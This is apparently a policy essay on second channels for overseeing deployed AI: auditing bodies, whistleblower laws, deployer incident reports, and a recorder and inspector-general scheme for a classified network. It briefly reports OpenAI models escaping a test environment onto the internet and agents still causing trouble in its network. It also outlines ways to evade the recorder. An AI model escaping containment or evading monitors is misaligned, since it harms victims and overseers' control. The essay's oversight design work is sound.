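*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) estimates that a public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. At $250,000 each per year, 300 employees would cost $75 million, while $10 million would pay for 40. The estimate is rough, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that CAISI is far too small to be the main check on the industry.

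Public bodies and private auditors can divide the work. Stein and colleagues compared nine oversight systems, in fields that included aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and found that governments tended to be more involved where the risks were severe and a few companies dominated the market. The paper recommends that public bodies run safety-critical AI tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could review a company's management and security, and run tests that only require sending prompts. The comparison doesn't show which division of work prevents the most harm, but the proposal makes sense for secret material, because governments already have staff with security clearances and have no commercial interest in winning the developer's next contract.

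A government's tests of a model give only the government a second channel. They do little to help a hospital find out whether its transcription tool adds symptoms that nobody mentioned, because AISI and CAISI don't test that hospital's software. A health regulator would have to send inspectors to the hospital and its integrator to check this.

### Protection for employees who report a problem

An employee who tells an outsider about a missing log could lose her job. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

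Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. That summer, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws didn't help them, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The laws may not protect an engineer who reports that her company has switched off a monitor, because switching it off may be legal.

Newer laws go further but leave gaps.

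- California's law on the most capable models protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.
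- Illinois also lets employees who work on such risks go directly to the state, while New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.
- The EU's general whistleblower rules extend to breaches of the AI Act, so they are less help with a danger that breaches nothing.
- The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

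The federal AI whistleblower protection bill dates from May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Disputed dismissals are hard to resolve even under a good law. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she rejects the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this. A law can help by requiring the employer to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

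These laws concentrate on developers, which is their main gap for deployments. An engineer at the integrator may be the first to see a fault in a hospital's transcription tool. The hospital's contract with the integrator could allow the integrator's staff to report safety problems to a named person at the hospital, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. This would cost almost nothing. It works best alongside a tamper-evident log, because the engineer can tell the hospital where to look and the hospital can check the log itself.

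### Incident reports from deployers as well as developers

If only developers have to report incidents, a regulator will hear only about the ones developers know of and admit to. A developer that can't see its customers' traffic could comply fully and report almost nothing. Deployers see more of the harm. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the system's provider first and then the authorities.

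Separate reports from the deployer and the integrator would also help a regulator estimate how many incidents it is missing. Suppose integrators report 30 incidents in a year and deployers report 40, with 20 on both lists. The deployers reported 20 of the integrators' 30, or two thirds. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 are two thirds of a total of about 60. The regulator knows of 50, so about ten are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an incident that is hard for one party to see is often hard for the other too.

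The estimate is useless if the two parties coordinate what they report, so each should file directly with the regulator. The regulator must also be able to tell when two reports describe the same event, and a shared reference number for each deployment would make this easier.

Reporting rules should cover some near misses. An internal team at OpenAI knew by late May that models had reached the open internet, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's admission that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. If OpenAI had been obliged to report any escape from a test environment, someone outside the company could have asked in June what it had done about the problem. A regulator might have ignored the report, but OpenAI's managers would have had to put an answer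 in writing.

Reporting is expensive for small deployers and can overwhelm a regulator with trivial complaints. A clinic with three doctors shouldn't have to file a form whenever its software misspells a drug's name. It could report serious harm immediately and send a yearly count of lesser faults, prepared with its integrator's help. The clinic should still check that count against the complaints it has received, since the integrator has a reason to keep the count low.

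### An example on a closed network

Outside researchers can't examine a classified deployment, and its victims may never learn that a computer was involved. In the United States, inspectors general are the officials best placed to examine one. They audit an agency from inside it, report to both its head and Congress, and already handle secret material. Their independence has limits, though. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on certain national security grounds, but the inspector general must then inform congressional committees.

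Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise reports and sends it 50,000 requests a month. An integrator runs the model on the agency's closed network. The developer's terms forbid using the model to compile profiles of citizens in bulk.

The agency puts a recorder on the only connection to the model. The recorder counts every request, computes the fingerprints and stores an encrypted copy of the prompts and answers for 90 days. The copy never leaves the network. The inspector general's office controls the recorder and holds the encryption key, and the integrator still keeps its own log.

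| Party | What it receives regularly | What it can ask for | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Full prompts and answers | The developer's help with a fault | The key to the recorder |
| Developer | Quarterly totals of requests, refusals and faults, with invented examples of the faults | More invented examples | Real prompts or the names of operations |
| Inspector general | The recorder's counts, 200 random requests a month with their answers, and reports from staff | Any record | Any power to switch off the model |
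| Legislature's intelligence committee | Totals and confirmed breaches twice a year, and immediate notice of any blocked inquiry | The inspector general's classified findings | Routine prompts |

In the first case, a careless integrator installs a software update that stops its log from recording one team's requests over a weekend. The recorder has counted 2,400 more requests than the log contains, so the inspector general's office sees the gap when it next compares the two and can recover the missing text from the encrypted copy. If the integrator had kept the only log, an inspector might never have learned of those requests.

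The recorder would miss some careless mistakes. It records only what goes into the model and what comes out, and the integrator's software might then attach a summary to the wrong person's file. The analysts who use the summaries are the best source on such errors, so they need an easy way to report them to someone other than the integrator.

A colluding integrator is harder to catch. Suppose it helps managers at the agency compile the forbidden profiles and labels the requests as routine research. Deleting them from its log would create a gap in the count, so it leaves them in and hopes nobody reads them. If 1 percent of requests are forbidden, a random monthly sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 percent are forbidden, the chance is 18 percent in any month but 91 percent over a year. These figures assume that the inspector's staff recognise a forbidden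 request, which may be difficult if the integrator has split the work into requests that look innocent.

The integrator could also install a second copy of the model on a machine that the recorder doesn't cover. No count or sample would reveal this. The inspector general would have to search the agency's machines for the model or hear about it from an engineer. A scheme that relied on the recorder alone would still be a single channel for detecting this kind of cheating, and an especially dangerous one because its complete records would look reassuring.

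Finally, suppose the agency's leaders openly decide that they need the profiles and that the law allows them, and the integrator follows orders. The inspector general will find the requests in the sample, but may conclude that breaking a supplier's terms is not illegal and so not her concern. The contract or a statute should therefore state in advance that she must check compliance with the terms. She would then report the breach to the legislature and tell the developer which term the agency had broken, without describing the operation.

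The developer could refuse to renew the contract but could not interrupt the work. A government that insists on "all lawful uses", as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, may reject even this arrangement, but it could still let the inspector general report only to the legislature. The developer would then learn nothing about misuse, but elected officials would have a source of information other than the agency.

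The legislature might do nothing, perhaps because its majority approves of the profiles or does not want to embarrass the president. The scheme would still have worked as monitoring, because the information reached people with the power to act, even though no recorder can make them use it.

### Objections from secrecy, privacy, cost and blurred responsibility

Secret agencies have good reason to worry about revealing totals as well as prompts, because a sudden rise in requests could show that an operation is about to begin. Sending the developer these totals quarterly, after a delay, removes most of that risk. The inspector general's staff need clearances, and each extra person with access could leak. But the agency already trusts the integrator's engineers with the same material, so a handful of cleared inspectors should add little risk.

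The privacy objection is more serious, because a second full copy of the prompts gives thieves another target. Encryption and a 90-day limit reduce the harm but don't eliminate it. Hospitals and law firms may therefore do better to keep only fingerprints and counts, even though they couldn't then recover a lost entry. Employees' privacy matters too, because nurses who think their manager will read everything they type may stop asking the assistant questions that make them look ignorant. It would help to have a rule that the reviewer may use the sample only to judge the system, not the staff.

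Some of these designs are cheap. Reading 200 requests a month at five minutes each takes about 17 hours of staff time. A recorder needs engineers to build and secure it, but several agencies could share one design. They would need someone independent to test it, because a flaw would affect them all. A public testing body costs tens of millions of dollars a year and makes sense only when many deployers and citizens benefit.

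A second channel can leave each party thinking that the other has dealt with an alert. The remedy is to name one person who has to respond and set a deadline. In the intelligence agency, an alert might go to the integrator first. If the integrator hasn't recorded what it did within three days, the system automatically sends the alert to the inspector general. This way, nobody has to investigate the same alert twice.

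### What could start now

A deployer can get most of the benefit of a second record by asking in its next contract for hourly fingerprints, an independent count from the cloud provider, and permission for the integrator's staff to contact the deployer about safety. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to get these terms alone, but a large hospital group or a government department has enough. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their contracts for buying AI, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Those contracts could also include these terms.

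The Pentagon could start by sending its inspector general the risk scores that Claude Gov's software already produces, without asking Anthropic for anything. The inspector general would need staff to read the interactions with worrying scores, as well as an occasional random sample to check that few risky interactions get low scores.

Developers could also agree now to search their records whenever a victim announces an attack by an AI system, and to publish a contact who is available at any hour to compare evidence with victims. This is in their own interest, since OpenAI's agents were still causing trouble in its own network three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

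Other designs need legislation, because a voluntary promise can't make a reluctant deployer report an incident, get AISI a model that Anthropic won't share, or protect an engineer from an employer that has changed its mind. If legislators have time for only one of these laws, protection for staff at developers, integrators and contractors is probably the best choice, because it needs no new agency and covers secret deployments that outside researchers can't see.
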